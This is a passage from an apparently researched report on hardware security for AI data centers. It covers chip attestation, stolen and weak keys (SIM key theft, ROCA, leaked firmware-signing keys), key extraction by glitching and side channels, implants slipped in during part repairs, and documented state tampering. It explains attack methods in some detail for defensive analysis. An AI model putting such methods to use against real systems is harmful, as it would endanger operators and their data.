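Two open-source projects aim to make the underlying technology common. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started in 2022, is a root-of-trust circuit that designers can build into processors, GPUs and other large chips. OpenPRoT is firmware for a separate chip that checks the rest of the server. OpenPRoT's *Attestation* describes a design in which this chip requests certificates and measurements from network cards, storage controllers and accelerators, compares them with reference values and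 can decide locally whether to trust each device. The chip also answers challenges from an outside verifier.

OpenPRoT can run without contacting an outside service, which suits an isolated cluster, but it doesn't give a key to a part that lacks one. Its designers assume that nobody can extract the secrets in the chip it runs on, and they leave manufacturing and key provisioning to the hardware makers.

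Compatibility is another problem. OpenPRoT's specification calls for SPDM version 1.3 or later, but NVIDIA's network parts use version 1.1. OpenPRoT plans to handle older or proprietary report formats through plug-ins, but someone has to write and maintain each one. The plug-ins also add code to the part that everyone else has to trust.

By 2026 NVIDIA was working on attestation for whole racks. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 GPUs with 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA says its protected mode covers the full rack. Nertney and Gilson (2026), both NVIDIA engineers, announced a June conference talk on attesting these chips and the switches between them as a single system. Their abstract lists inconsistent implementations, gaps in standards for attestation policy, and the difficulty of binding parts together so that an attacker can't relay answers or substitute parts. NVIDIA therefore still regarded these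 as open problems in mid-2026.

NVIDIA also offers Fleet Intelligence, a service that monitors GPUs across a data center and verifies the integrity of their firmware. It may persuade more operators to use the attestation their hardware already supports, but it concentrates on GPUs, which are among the parts that attestation covers best.

Guo and Tomlinson call threats to firmware integrity among the most significant for AI data centers, giving BMCs, startup firmware, network cards, GPUs and storage controllers as examples. New servers can already measure most of these parts, except for some storage controllers. Programmable logic and power supplies get less attention, even though an operator may have fewer ways to check them.

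### Parts too small for a key

On the GB200 switch tray, a root-of-trust chip measures the FPGA's configuration in flash. A root-of-trust chip could measure a CPLD's configuration too, but this is harder if the CPLD stores it internally, as many do. The chip would then have to read it through the CPLD's programming interface, and altered logic might be able to interfere with the read.

Smaller parts have less room for cryptography. In *Supply Chain Verification of Hardware Components Using Open-Source Root of Trust*, Sukhomlinov, Schilder and colleagues (2020) point out that public-key signatures take a lot of silicon. They propose symmetric cryptography instead, which often needs fewer logic gates and in which a part and its verifier share one secret key.

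Sharing a key creates a different problem, because anyone who reads the verifier's copy can imitate the part. Sukhomlinov and colleagues propose keeping the copies in a security chip, in memory that only the chip's unchangeable firmware can read. At startup, that firmware finds the parts on the board's slow buses and challenges each one. If it lacks a part's key, it requests the key from the manufacturer, which encrypts it so that only this firmware can decrypt it. The chip then blocks access to the keys before running any updatable code.

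The proposal makes keys affordable for more parts, but every manufacturer would have to provision them, keep records and run a service that releases keys to the right customers. That would be a heavy burden for a company that sells fan controllers for a few dollars. A plain voltage regulator or a resistor has no processor to answer a challenge, and adding one would create more firmware to protect.

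A key would also not protect some parts, because a genuine part can still carry out a harmful command, as the regulator did in the PMFault attack. A fixed voltage limit in the regulator, or a bus that carries commands only from chips that need to send them, would have been a better defense. Such restrictions work even on parts that will never attest, but the board's designer has to build them in before the server is sold.

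## Stolen, leaked and weak keys

An identity key proves a chip's identity only while nobody has a copy outside the chip. An attacker with a copy can build a device that presents the chip's certificate, signs every nonce and reports whatever measurements the verifier expects. An attacker can steal the key before the chip leaves the factory or years later, and some keys are so weak that an attacker can calculate them without touching the chip.

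### How a false chip gets a real certificate

During provisioning, the factory's certificate authority signs a public key that equipment on the production line sends it. It can't examine circuits, so a chip with a hardware Trojan gets the same kind of certificate as an untampered one. Someone who controlled the production line could also submit a public key that belongs to no chip and keep the matching private key on an ordinary computer. The maker might notice that there were more certificates than chips, but chips that fail testing could help an insider hide some of the extra certificates.

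Copying is easiest if the factory uses key injection, in which a machine outside the chip generates the private key and writes it into the chip, for instance by burning tiny fuses. Whoever runs the machine can keep a copy. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an analysis of chip supply chains by a blockchain research organization, gives Intel's provisioning secret for SGX as an example of key injection and rejects the method altogether. A chip whose key has been copied is identical to one whose key is still secret, whereas a hardware Trojan leaves a physical trace that an inspector might find.

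A chip can instead generate its own key from electrical noise and store it in memory that no other circuit can write to, or derive the key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Flashbots warns that someone might still extract the key if the chip is poorly protected, and as many as ten parties may handle a chip during packaging, testing and other steps before delivery. A chip could avoid this risk by not generating its key until it reaches the buyer. But then the maker isn't there to certify the new key, and the buyer needs some other evidence that the chip is genuine.

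NVIDIA doesn't specify whether the ConnectX-8 network card generates the private key for its factory certificate or receives the key from outside.

### The SIM card keys

States have targeted chip keys in bulk before. A SIM card holds a secret key that identifies a phone subscriber, and the phone company needs a copy to recognize the card. The manufacturer burns a key into each card and sends the phone company a file of the keys. Gemalto, incorporated in the Netherlands, was the largest SIM card manufacturer and made about 2 billion cards a year.

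The Intercept (2015) published documents from the NSA contractor Edward Snowden that describe how the British agency GCHQ, with NSA support, collected these files. Operatives searched the private emails of staff at phone companies and SIM manufacturers for technical terms, then intercepted the files in transit. Many manufacturers sent them by email or file transfer with encryption that the agencies could break, and occasionally with none. In one two-week trial, six email addresses yielded 85,000 keys. The agencies took millions of keys in the three months of 2010 that the documents cover. On a slide about Gemalto, GCHQ also wrote "believe we have their entire network".

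Gemalto (2015) replied six days later that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened". It had detected two sophisticated intrusions in the summer of 2010, but said they reached only its office networks, where it stored no SIM keys. It also said it already sent keys through a secure transfer system, with rare exceptions, so a massive theft from Gemalto was impossible. Four of the twelve phone companies in the documents had never bought its cards, including the Somali one that reportedly lost 300,000 keys.

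These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Somali keys could have come from another manufacturer. GCHQ's own documents record that its method failed against Pakistani networks, and Gemalto says those networks used its secure transfer system. Gemalto's assurance about its inner networks is weaker evidence, because the company had a commercial interest in giving it and had spent less than a week investigating events more than four years old. But Gemalto accepts that two states probably ran an operation to steal chip keys on their way from manufacturers to customers, which is the most important point for attestation.

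SIM cards are unusually exposed because their keys are shared secrets, so a second copy has to exist. Attestation normally uses key pairs, and the maker needs only the public half. If a chip generates its own key, there is no file of private keys to steal, but key injection can create one. The proposal by Sukhomlinov and colleagues to give small parts symmetric keys would also create a file of secret keys, because each manufacturer would have to keep copies and deliver them to customers.

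### Keys that an attacker can calculate

Generating the key inside the chip doesn't help if the chip generates it badly. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that a widely used library in Infineon's security chips, including TPMs, produced RSA keys that others could calculate. The attack is known as ROCA.

An RSA public key contains a number *N* = *pq*, where *p* and *q* are secret primes. Anyone who finds *p* can calculate the private key. For a 2048-bit key, *p* should be a random prime of 1,024 bits. Infineon's library, probably to save time, only produced primes of the form

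*p* = *kM* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

where *M* is the product of the first 126 primes, a fixed number of 971 bits. Only *k* and *a* vary. That leaves about 53 bits for *k* and 256 for *a*, so *p* contains some 309 bits of randomness.

Guessing 309 bits is still infeasible, but a method Don Coppersmith devised in the 1990s can recover a whole prime from about half the information in it. The remainder when *p* is divided by a known number of at least 512 bits provides enough information. An attacker who guessed *a* would know the remainder for *M*, and *M* is 971 bits long, far longer than the method needs.

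Nemec and colleagues therefore replaced *M* with one of its divisors, *M*′, which has about 553 bits. The primes still have the same form, with a larger *k* that Coppersmith's method can find. The remainders of the powers of 65537 repeat much sooner on division by *M*′, which leaves only about 21 billion to try. At 0.2 seconds each, this takes at most 141 years on one processor core, and half that on average. The work divides easily among many cores. At 2017 prices for rented servers, factoring a 2048-bit key cost at most about $40,000.

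The team factored randomly chosen 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys. For 2,048-bit keys, it generated 137,000 on an affected card, picked the 24 that needed the fewest guesses, and factored each within a week. The estimate for a typical key is therefore an extrapolation, which is safe because the running time is proportional to the number of guesses.

The structure also shows in the public key. Since both primes leave a power of 65537 as their remainder, so does their product:

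*N* ≡ 65537ᵃ⁺ᵇ (mod *M*)

where *b* is the exponent for *q*. A computer can check this in microseconds, which lets owners find their weak keys and attackers find their targets. Among 41 laptop models that Nemec and colleagues examined, about 24 percent had TPMs that produced weak keys. An attacker who factored a TPM's permanent identity key could create another key outside the TPM and have remote systems trust it. The attacker would need only the public key and no access to the machine. The owner couldn't change the identity key, and replacing the chip was so impractical that it usually meant replacing the laptop.

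ROCA affects only RSA keys generated by that library, and many newer chips use elliptic curves instead. ROCA is still strong evidence that a standard security certification can miss a fatal flaw in key generation, because the library had gone through such evaluations and the flaw dated from 2012 or earlier.

A processor can also lose its source of randomness after it leaves the factory. Google's security researchers found that AMD processors checked microcode updates, which change how the processor carries out instructions, with an example key printed in a NIST publication. AMD had reused the key from its first Zen processors until at least the fourth generation. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports that an attacker with high privileges could use the key to forge valid updates. One example update made the processor's random-number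 instruction always return 4, so an attacker could predict any key that software generated from that instruction alone.

### Keys that sign firmware

The largest known leaks involve keys that sign firmware rather than keys that identify a device. This matters because attestation can still detect some of the damage from a stolen signing key.

| Stolen key | What the thief can do | Can attestation expose it? |
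| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity key of one chip | Answer challenges as that chip | No |
| Key of a factory's certificate authority | Create new identities | Not from the certificates, but an operator's own device list would reject them |
| Firmware-signing key | Make genuine chips accept altered firmware | Yes, if an honest root of trust hashes the firmware |
| Key that signs reference manifests | Declare the hash of altered firmware correct | Not if the verifier accepts the new manifest automatically |

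Intel's Boot Guard, which checks the first firmware a computer runs, relies on signing keys that belong to the computer's maker. The maker burns a hash of its public key into fuses, and that key verifies a second key, which signs a description of the permitted firmware. In April 2023 a ransomware gang broke into MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and later released 1.5 terabytes of its data, including private keys for Boot Guard.

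In 2024, the firmware security company Binarly disclosed PKfail, a problem affecting Secure Boot, which checks the software that runs after the first firmware. A master key called the Platform Key controls the lists of permitted and forbidden software (Binarly, 2024). The firmware supplier AMI had generated test keys as examples and labeled them "DO NOT TRUST", but computer makers shipped products with them. The private half of one test key was in a public online repository from January to June 2023. According to *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024), only a four-character password protected the private key.

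| Leak | Private keys | Products affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenovo firmware code, 2022 | 5 for Boot Guard, 1 for sensor firmware | 47 |
| MSI, 2023 | 4 for Boot Guard | 116 |
| MSI, 2023 | 27 for firmware images | 57 |
| PKfail, disclosed 2024 | 22 test keys, at least one of them leaked | Almost 900 |
| Clevo, 2025 | 2 for Boot Guard | At least 15 firmware images |

Most of these figures come from Matrosov and Pagani, who work at Binarly. They count 116 products affected by the MSI keys, while Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) lists 166, and neither page explains the difference. The PKfail total, which TechRadar's *Secure Boot has a major security issue* quotes from Binarly, includes products whose test key isn't known to have leaked. Binarly counts them as compromised because AMI probably gave the same keys to many companies. About 10 percent of the 80,000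 firmware images in Binarly's collection contained a test key.

Few of these products are likely to be in an AI cluster, but servers aren't exempt. Binarly listed Supermicro, which makes many AI servers, among the makers affected by PKfail and the MSI leak, although PC Gamer's *Intel Boot Guard private keys have reportedly leaked* reports that Supermicro's own review found no products affected by the leak. On some Supermicro servers, part of the BMC's startup code is signed with another key labeled "DO NOT TRUST". Supermicro replied that this key hadn't leaked and that it guards the key like a production key. Matrosov and Pagani accept that the key hasn't leaked but doubt that it is guarded as well as a production key. In May 2025 they found it still in use in the latest firmware.

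If an attacker uses a leaked Boot Guard key to install malicious firmware, the processor accepts the signature. A separate root-of-trust chip that hashes the flash would still report a hash that doesn't match the expected value, and attestation would fail. But if the firmware sends the first measurement to the TPM, malicious firmware can send the hash of the legitimate version.

After the breach, Binarly compared MSI's published firmware images with earlier releases and found no malicious code. This is good evidence that nobody had used the leak to tamper with MSI's official updates by then, though an attacker could still install signed malicious firmware on individual machines.

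### Taking a key out of a finished chip

An attacker who can't get a key at the factory can try to extract it from a chip in use. The memory-bus attack TEE.fail extracted keys from Intel processors by observing encrypted traffic. Other attacks target the chip that holds the key.

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) targets the AMD Secure Processor, a small processor inside AMD's server chips that manages SEV's keys. The researchers used voltage glitching, the method that later broke the Xbox One, to run their own code on the Secure Processor in all three generations of Zen processors then on the market. They report that they could extract the keys behind SEV's attestation. Glitching requires physical access to a processor, but attackers can buy their own, extract its key and use it to fake reports for another machine without touching that machine.

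AMD had tried to limit the damage from flawed firmware by making SEV-SNP's attestation key depend on the firmware version, so that a processor with old firmware couldn't sign as if it had newer firmware. But the researchers could extract the underlying secrets and calculate a valid key for any version, which let them forge reports that appeared to come from fully updated firmware.

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes how to recover ECDSA private keys from Infineon's security chips by recording their electromagnetic field, without a glitch. To sign a message, the chip picks a random number *k* and calculates its inverse, *k*⁻¹. The time this took in Infineon's code varied slightly with the numbers involved, and Roche used those differences to recover *k*. As in TEE.fail, one known *k* is enough to calculate the private key. Attestation makes the attack easier, because the chip has to sign whenever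 someone sends it a challenge.

Roche carried out the full attack on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites, and found the same flaw in an Infineon TPM. The attacker needs a few minutes with the chip. The analysis afterwards took about 24 hours, but Roche thinks more engineering could cut that to less than an hour. According to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*, the equipment was worth €11,000. The flaw had been in Infineon's library for about 14 years and went undetected in about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of the Common Criteria, the main international certification scheme for security chips.

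Skill is a bigger obstacle than money, at least for the first attacker. Roche's project took two years. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes an attempt by an engineer at the security company NCC Group to repeat it in two weeks, using a homemade probe built from thin cable and a salvaged copper tube. Kondziela captured the same signals but ran out of time before recovering a key. This suggests that repeating a published attack is much easier than finding it, though Kondziela had not yet done the hardest part of the analysis.

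Infineon has fixed the library, so new chips should resist EUCLEAK. Someone who intercepts a server with an older TPM in transit could extract the key in a few minutes, if they can open the server and place a probe over the chip. They could leave the server as they found it and later replace the TPM with a programmable chip that uses the stolen key. The replacement would still match the operator's record of which TPM belongs in that server.

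Physical access isn't always necessary, either, as the software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors showed.

### Revoking a key

The issuer can revoke a stolen key by adding its certificate to a list, and verifiers that check the list reject the certificate from then on. If a thief has taken one chip's key, revocation does little harm, because the owner loses only the ability to attest that part.

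Revoking a shared key is much more disruptive. If an attacker steals the signing key of a factory's certificate authority and creates a thousand false identities, the verifier can't tell them from the factory's real ones. Rejecting only certificates dated after the theft doesn't work, because the thief can backdate the forged ones. The issuer has to revoke the authority itself, and every genuine chip from that factory then fails attestation too. An AI developer with tens of thousands of affected GPUs or network cards would have to shut them down, replace their certificates or ignore the failures.

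If a factory's signing key is stolen, an operator that recorded each device's certificate on delivery can keep accepting those certificates and reject all others from that factory. This works for devices that arrived before the theft, but the operator has to know when that was, and newer devices need another check.

Companies could limit the damage by using more keys, each for fewer products, though more keys are harder to keep track of. Matrosov and Pagani counted 178 different Secure Boot Platform Keys in Lenovo's firmware from 2021 to 2025, but only four in Supermicro's and two in HPE's. They note that a few keys are easier to protect, but one leak then forces an update of every product that uses the leaked key.

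Some keys can't be revoked. Boot Guard's hash is in fuses that nobody can change, so an affected computer will always accept the leaked key. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) wrote in *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (October 2025) that Clevo, a laptop manufacturer, had reportedly withdrawn the software package containing its keys but had announced no fix. Clevo's firmware also goes into other companies' computers, and most of the manufacturers that CERT/CC contacted had not said whether their products were affected. Owners of products with a PKfail test key, by contrast, can replace it, and CERT/CC points them to a tool for this. Binarly found almost no new firmware affected by PKfail in 2025.

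DICE allows partial recovery after a theft, because the secret *s*₁ behind a chip's keys depends on both its firmware and the device secret *s*₀. An attacker who steals *s*₁ can impersonate the chip only as a chip running that firmware. An update gives the chip a new *s*₁, which the attacker can't calculate, and the verifier can then refuse the old version. An update doesn't help if the attacker has *s*₀, because the attacker can calculate the new *s*₁ too. In the AMD attack, updates likewise failed to protect keys tied to firmware versions.

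### Noticing a quiet theft

An issuer can revoke a stolen key only after someone discovers the theft. A verifier could raise an alarm if devices in two racks present the same certificate at once, or if a certificate is presented from a server that the operator has switched off. It could also give the device a new random value at each check and ask for it back at the next. If the original device and a copy are both in use, one will eventually return an outdated value.

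Neither method works if the attacker removes the genuine part and puts the copy in its place, because only one device then responds, and a careful attacker would also transfer any stored value. The methods also fail if the two devices report to different verifiers. A GPU in one company's cluster and its copy in another's would look normal to both companies unless the issuer or a shared service compared their records. A developer that runs one verifier for all its data centers can at least search its own fleet for duplicates. If its cluster is cut off from the internet, though, someone has to bring in new revocation lists regularly, or the verifier will keep accepting revoked keys.

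The public record of stolen keys is probably a poor guide to how often states steal them. The MSI keys became known because criminals published them, and the PKfail and Clevo keys because companies left them in files that anyone could download. The PKfail key attracted little attention even while it was public. A state has no reason to publish the keys it steals. Gemalto noticed intrusions in 2010 but couldn't identify the attackers, and it connected the intrusions to the two agencies only in 2015, after journalists published the documents.

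## Parts replaced during repair and return

An operator that keeps a list of its own devices can reject a stolen identity even if the certificate is valid. But the list must be updated whenever a part fails, and in a large cluster parts fail every day. Each repair gives someone a reason to open a server, bring in hardware from outside and register a new device with the verifier.

### From a failed part to its replacement

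*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs its AI servers. Monitoring software takes a machine offline when its error data look wrong, and the machine then undergoes many hours of stress tests. If it fails, a diagnosis program looks for the fault among more than 100 replaceable parts. A technician carries out the action the program prescribes, and the tests run again. This repeats until the machine passes or, after too many rounds, an expert takes over. For a processor fault, the technician first reseats the processor (takes it out and puts it back), then swaps it, and finally swaps the motherboard.

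According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), repairs range from a reboot to handing the server to the vendor, and a repaired server must pass a stress test of 2 to 2.5 hours. *AIReSim* (2026) simulates clusters in which servers from a spare pool replace those under repair. The spares run other jobs while they wait, so an operator has to guard them as closely as the training servers they may replace.

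Operators replace parts under a maker's support through a process called return merchandise authorization (RMA). In the service manual for its DGX GB200 system, NVIDIA (2025) tells operators to request an RMA number and to install only replacements that NVIDIA supplies. The manual covers power supplies, the modules that manage them, and cache drives. For anything else, operators have to ask NVIDIA for instructions. Makers commonly repair returned parts and send them out again, so a replacement may have spent months in another company's server.

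Outside companies can also control the pace of repairs. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators in which repair time depended mainly on external servicing schedules.

### When a new identity joins the inventory

Suppose a network card fails and the maker ships a genuine replacement. Someone intercepts the package, solders an implant onto the card's board and sends it on. After the technician installs the card, the verifier reports a mismatch because the card's certificate is not on the operator's list. The administrator finds a valid repair order and approves the change. The card passes attestation, and the operator's records now list it as the correct card for that server.

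The maker could send the new card's certificate to the operator separately, so that the operator knows which card to expect. The operator could then detect a substitute card, but not something added to the correct card.

Parts without keys get less scrutiny. Under NVIDIA's procedure for replacing the module that manages a GB200 rack's power supplies, the technician copies the new module's network address from its label and gives it to the administrator, who configures the module on the network. This is weak evidence of the module's identity, because anyone can print a label and a network address is not a secret. For a cache drive, the technician checks that the operating system lists the new drive, using a serial number and firmware version that the drive itself reports.

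Replacing a motherboard can also replace the TPM, which many servers have on that board or on a module attached to it. The manufacturer binds the platform certificate to the TPM, so if the TPM changes, the operator can no longer compare the server's parts against that certificate. The operator needs a new certificate and has to trust whoever issues it.

Reseating a part doesn't change the inventory. The technician opens the server, removes a part and puts the same one back, so every serial number and certificate still matches. While a memory module is out, someone could add an interposer to its socket without causing a mismatch. Wen and colleagues say many failures may need only a reseat.

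### How many parts a cluster replaces

Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. Meta has published the most useful counts. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's training run on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faults in GPU memory another 72. The annual rate is

(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 9%

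or about 25 GPUs a day in a cluster of 100,000.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Of the job's 678 interruptions, GPU memory caused 155 and faulty GPU computation caused 50. The job averaged 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, so with eight GPUs per server the counts cover about 74 days. The combined rate for the two GPU causes is therefore about 3 percent a year, a third of the Llama 3 figure. Meta had fixed some causes of failure and was quicker to isolate malfunctioning GPUs.

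But the same paper reports a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day. Scaling up the rate from the smaller job would give only about 29 a day.

| Basis | GPU faults per year | GPU faults per day among 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 run | 9% of GPUs | 25 |
| Job on 32,000 GPUs | 3% of GPUs | 9 |
| One failure every 18 minutes, with the same share of GPU faults as the 32,000-GPU job | 9% of GPUs | 24 |

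So 25 a day is still a reasonable upper estimate for GPU swaps. The true number is probably well below that, because a restart or a reseat fixes some faults and one bad machine can interrupt a job repeatedly. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

The total number of replaced parts could be higher, because these counts include only faults that stopped a training job. A failed power supply usually doesn't stop a job, because servers have spares. In a GB200 rack, a technician can replace a power supply while the rack keeps running. The evidence for newer GPUs doesn't give a replacement rate. Google trained its diagnosis program on 81,015 repair histories from H100 servers and 18,481 from B200 servers, but Wen and colleagues don't say how many servers these came from or how many repairs needed a new part.

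Avoiding repairs by switching off every server that develops a fault would be far too expensive for most operators. At a fault rate of 3 to 9 percent of GPUs a year, an operator would lose between a quarter and a half of its eight-GPU servers within a year if the faults were permanent and occurred at random.

### Replacement parts that attack

In *Shattered Trust* (2018), Shwartz and colleagues studied what a malicious replacement touchscreen could do to an otherwise genuine phone. In one attack, the screen reports touches that nobody made, which lets it act as the phone's user. In the other, it triggers a buffer overflow, where software writes more data than it has reserved space for, and the attacker can then run privileged operations.

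The second technique matters more for servers. Shwartz and colleagues found that drivers for a phone's internal parts, unlike those for plug-in accessories, are written on the assumption that the hardware is trustworthy. Server software could easily be written the same way, for example where a BMC reads data from a fan controller or a power supply. An attack that exploited this assumption would leave startup measurements correct, as FitzPatrick's debug-port implants do.

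The experiment doesn't show that any server has such a flaw. A data-center operator can also insist on parts from the manufacturer, whereas a phone owner often gets a screen of unknown origin from an independent shop.

The counterfeit Cisco switches that Janushkevich examined are better evidence about business equipment, since they passed a company's checks and were put into use. But they arrived as whole switches rather than spare parts, and nobody found a backdoor in them. The fraud came to light when the company requested replacements. A similar request would be less likely to reveal an implant in a genuine switch.

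### What leaves with a failed part

Failed parts can also leak secrets when they are returned. GPU memory is a fairly small worry because it loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but drives keep their data. In its manual, NVIDIA tells operators to return failed cache drives and treats disk encryption as optional. A failed drive may not respond to an erase command, yet a laboratory could still read its memory chips. Encrypting the drive from its first day of use avoids this problem if the key is stored elsewhere.

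A returned motherboard may contain BMC passwords and network settings in flash, and a TPM that protects disk keys. A GPU or network card contains its identity key. Someone at a repair depot could take as long as they need to extract that key, using methods like those researchers used on AMD's and Infineon's chips. The maker can't revoke the card's certificate if it plans to send the repaired card to another customer, so the operator should delete the card from its own list of trusted cards as soon as the card leaves the server.

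### People with a reason to open the server

Guo and Tomlinson name contractors among the possible insider threats to AI data centers, but leave security measures for personnel and the supply chain to separate work. Diamond and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that replaces its servers at night and on weekends to avoid downtime, with help from the seller's technicians. The new machines contain counterfeit parts with malware. The company notices only because the machines are 25 percent slower and send traffic to unfamiliar addresses.

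AI developers are under similar pressure, because a failed server can leave thousands of GPUs idle. Google's program reduced average downtime by 18 percent on its H100 servers. Faster repairs don't have to be less secure, but developers will have to weigh any check that adds an hour against the goal of reducing downtime.

An attacker may be able to cause or fake a fault instead of waiting for one. Chen and Oswald's PMFault experiments showed that someone with control of a server's software could permanently damage its processor. Google's diagnosis depends heavily on test results from the machine under repair, and on one of its platforms the share of correct diagnoses fell from 96 to 24 percent without them. An attacker who could falsify those results might be able to choose which part the technician replaces. Nobody has reported such an attack, and it would help only someone who had already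 tampered with the spares or recruited the technician.

### Which safeguards would find an implant

| Response | What it can catch or prevent | Does it find an implant with no identity? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attestation after every repair | Counterfeit chips, altered firmware | No |
| Updated platform certificate | Later swaps of listed parts | No |
| Escorted work | A technician who adds or steals hardware | Only if the escort sees and recognizes it |
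| Destroying failed parts | Theft of data and keys | No |
| Sealed spares | Tampering after someone applied the seal | No, though a broken seal is a warning |

Attestation after a repair is still worth doing because it takes little time compared with hours of stress tests. An operator should require it before the server receives any model weights or keys. NVIDIA's manual recommends a stress test of about 20 minutes after service, but that test checks only that the parts work.

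Such tests could catch a poorly made implant by accident. Google's tests compare the speed and width of internal connections with expected values, and the WireTap team had to slow a server's memory to read it. A well-made implant on a slow management bus would probably pass them.

Updating the platform certificate is also risky. Diamond and colleagues' design lets customers create their own baseline for a machine. If a customer does this after an attacker has swapped a part, the baseline lists the attacker's part as correct.

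Operators can afford to escort repair technicians. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 20 escorts working eight-hour shifts if each of its 80 failures a day required a two-hour visit. The bigger problem is that an escort may not recognize tampering. Google's list of component types includes an "Interposer", presumably an ordinary adapter board, so an escort who sees a technician fit a small board between two parts can't assume that anything is wrong. An escort also can't see an implant that was already inside the spare part.

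Seals protect a spare only after someone applies them, so a seal applied at a repair depot can't reveal earlier tampering there. Operators could instead buy new spares with the original servers, record their certificates on delivery and store them under guard. An attacker would then have to tamper with the parts before the cluster opened, without knowing which ones the operator would use. At the rates above, a three-year supply for 100,000 GPUs would be about 9,500 to 27,000 GPUs, which would tie up a lot of money in storage.

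The maker wants failed parts back, so an operator that wants to destroy them has to negotiate the right to keep them. Destroying them also destroys any evidence of tampering. Since the operator no longer needs the failed parts, it makes sense to have some of them physically inspected first, including by methods that would ruin a working chip.

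## Reported cases of state tampering with hardware

To hide an implant in a spare part, someone has to intercept the package before it reaches the customer. The NSA has intercepted new network equipment and installed implants in it, according to its own documents. Few other reports of state tampering have evidence that good. Some are based on physical specimens or an official's confirmation of the operation, and the weakest are based only on anonymous sources.

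| Case | Best public evidence | Would attestation have noticed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSA implants in intercepted shipments | The agency's own documents | Perhaps, if the implant was altered firmware |
| Weakened cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG | Internal histories of two spy agencies and a parliamentary inquiry | No |
| Exploding pagers in Lebanon, 2024 | The devices, and confirmation from the Israeli government | No |
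| Spy chips on Supermicro server boards | Anonymous sources, no specimen | Probably not |
| Hidden radios in Chinese power inverters | Two anonymous sources | No |
| Trackers in shipments of AI servers | Anonymous sources | No |
| Backdoors in NVIDIA's H20 chip | A regulator's accusation without technical evidence | No, if they were part of the design |
| Implants in Ledger cryptocurrency wallets, 2026 (culprit unknown) | Several specimens, one of which the maker confirmed | No |

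### Shipments opened on the way to the customer

*Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal article by the head of an NSA unit, describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers bound for its targets, took them to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repackaged the equipment and sent it on. One shipment was for the internet backbone of the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment. Several months later, a beacon in that equipment contacted the NSA, which discovered that Syria's mobile phone network used the same backbone. The agency could then automatically collect records of who called whom and from where.

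The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* describes another operation, based on a 2013 NSA slide. The agency intercepted an order from a manufacturer in China for a network that carried classified phone calls, and put beacons in the equipment. According to the leaked documents, French intelligence also supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002, and by 2004 could read everything on them. That report came from one source with indirect access, so it is much weaker evidence than the NSA's account of its own work.

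The 2010 article is strong evidence because its author was writing for colleagues and had no reason to mislead the public. As head of the unit, the author may have exaggerated how useful its work was, but is unlikely to have invented a Syrian operation that other parts of the agency were using.

The article doesn't explain what a beacon was. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* notes that it gives no information about specific Cisco products or implant techniques, although leaked photographs show NSA staff opening a Cisco box. A modern attestation check would have had a good chance of catching the beacons if they were altered firmware, but would have missed them if they were added parts. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company began shipping some equipment to false addresses, according to Schneier on Security's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil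 NSA Interception* (2015).

### What the NSA had available to install

The NSA's 2008 catalog lists implants with their own transmitters as well as the retroreflectors. For IRONCHEF, the NSA added a chip with a two-way radio to a management bus in an HP ProLiant server and exploited the server's startup firmware to communicate with the chip. If the owner removed the agency's spying software, an operator could use the radio link to find out why and reinstall it. Attestation today might detect a change to the startup firmware but would not reveal the chip.

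FIREWALK fitted inside an Ethernet socket, where it could copy gigabit traffic and inject its own packets. COTTONMOUTH-I hid a radio and a small computer inside a USB plug. GINSU relied on an implant on a desktop computer's PCI bus, which could restore spying software after the owner reinstalled the operating system. A verifier could notice an unexpected device on the bus, but an Ethernet socket contains nothing that can respond to an attestation challenge.

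GINSU was already in use, and IRONCHEF was ready for delivery. FIREWALK was a prototype priced at $537,000 for 50 units, or nearly $11,000 each, and COTTONMOUTH-I cost about twice as much. The catalog's firmware implants for firewalls needed no added hardware, and it lists several as deployed on many targets. One of these, JETPLOW, cost nothing per unit and worked on Cisco's ASA 5505, the firewall in which Elkins later hid a $2 chip. So the agency seems to have used altered firmware where it could, even though it had a catalog of hardware implants.

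### When the seller is the attacker

In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported that the CIA and the German intelligence service BND had secretly bought Crypto AG in 1970. They based this on the two agencies' internal histories. The company sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, and many customers received models whose encryption the agencies had weakened to read the messages. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993.

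Attestation would have made these machines look more trustworthy. They were genuine products that worked as the manufacturer intended, and the manufacturer would have issued the certificates and the reference hashes. A customer could have found the weakness only by analyzing the cipher.

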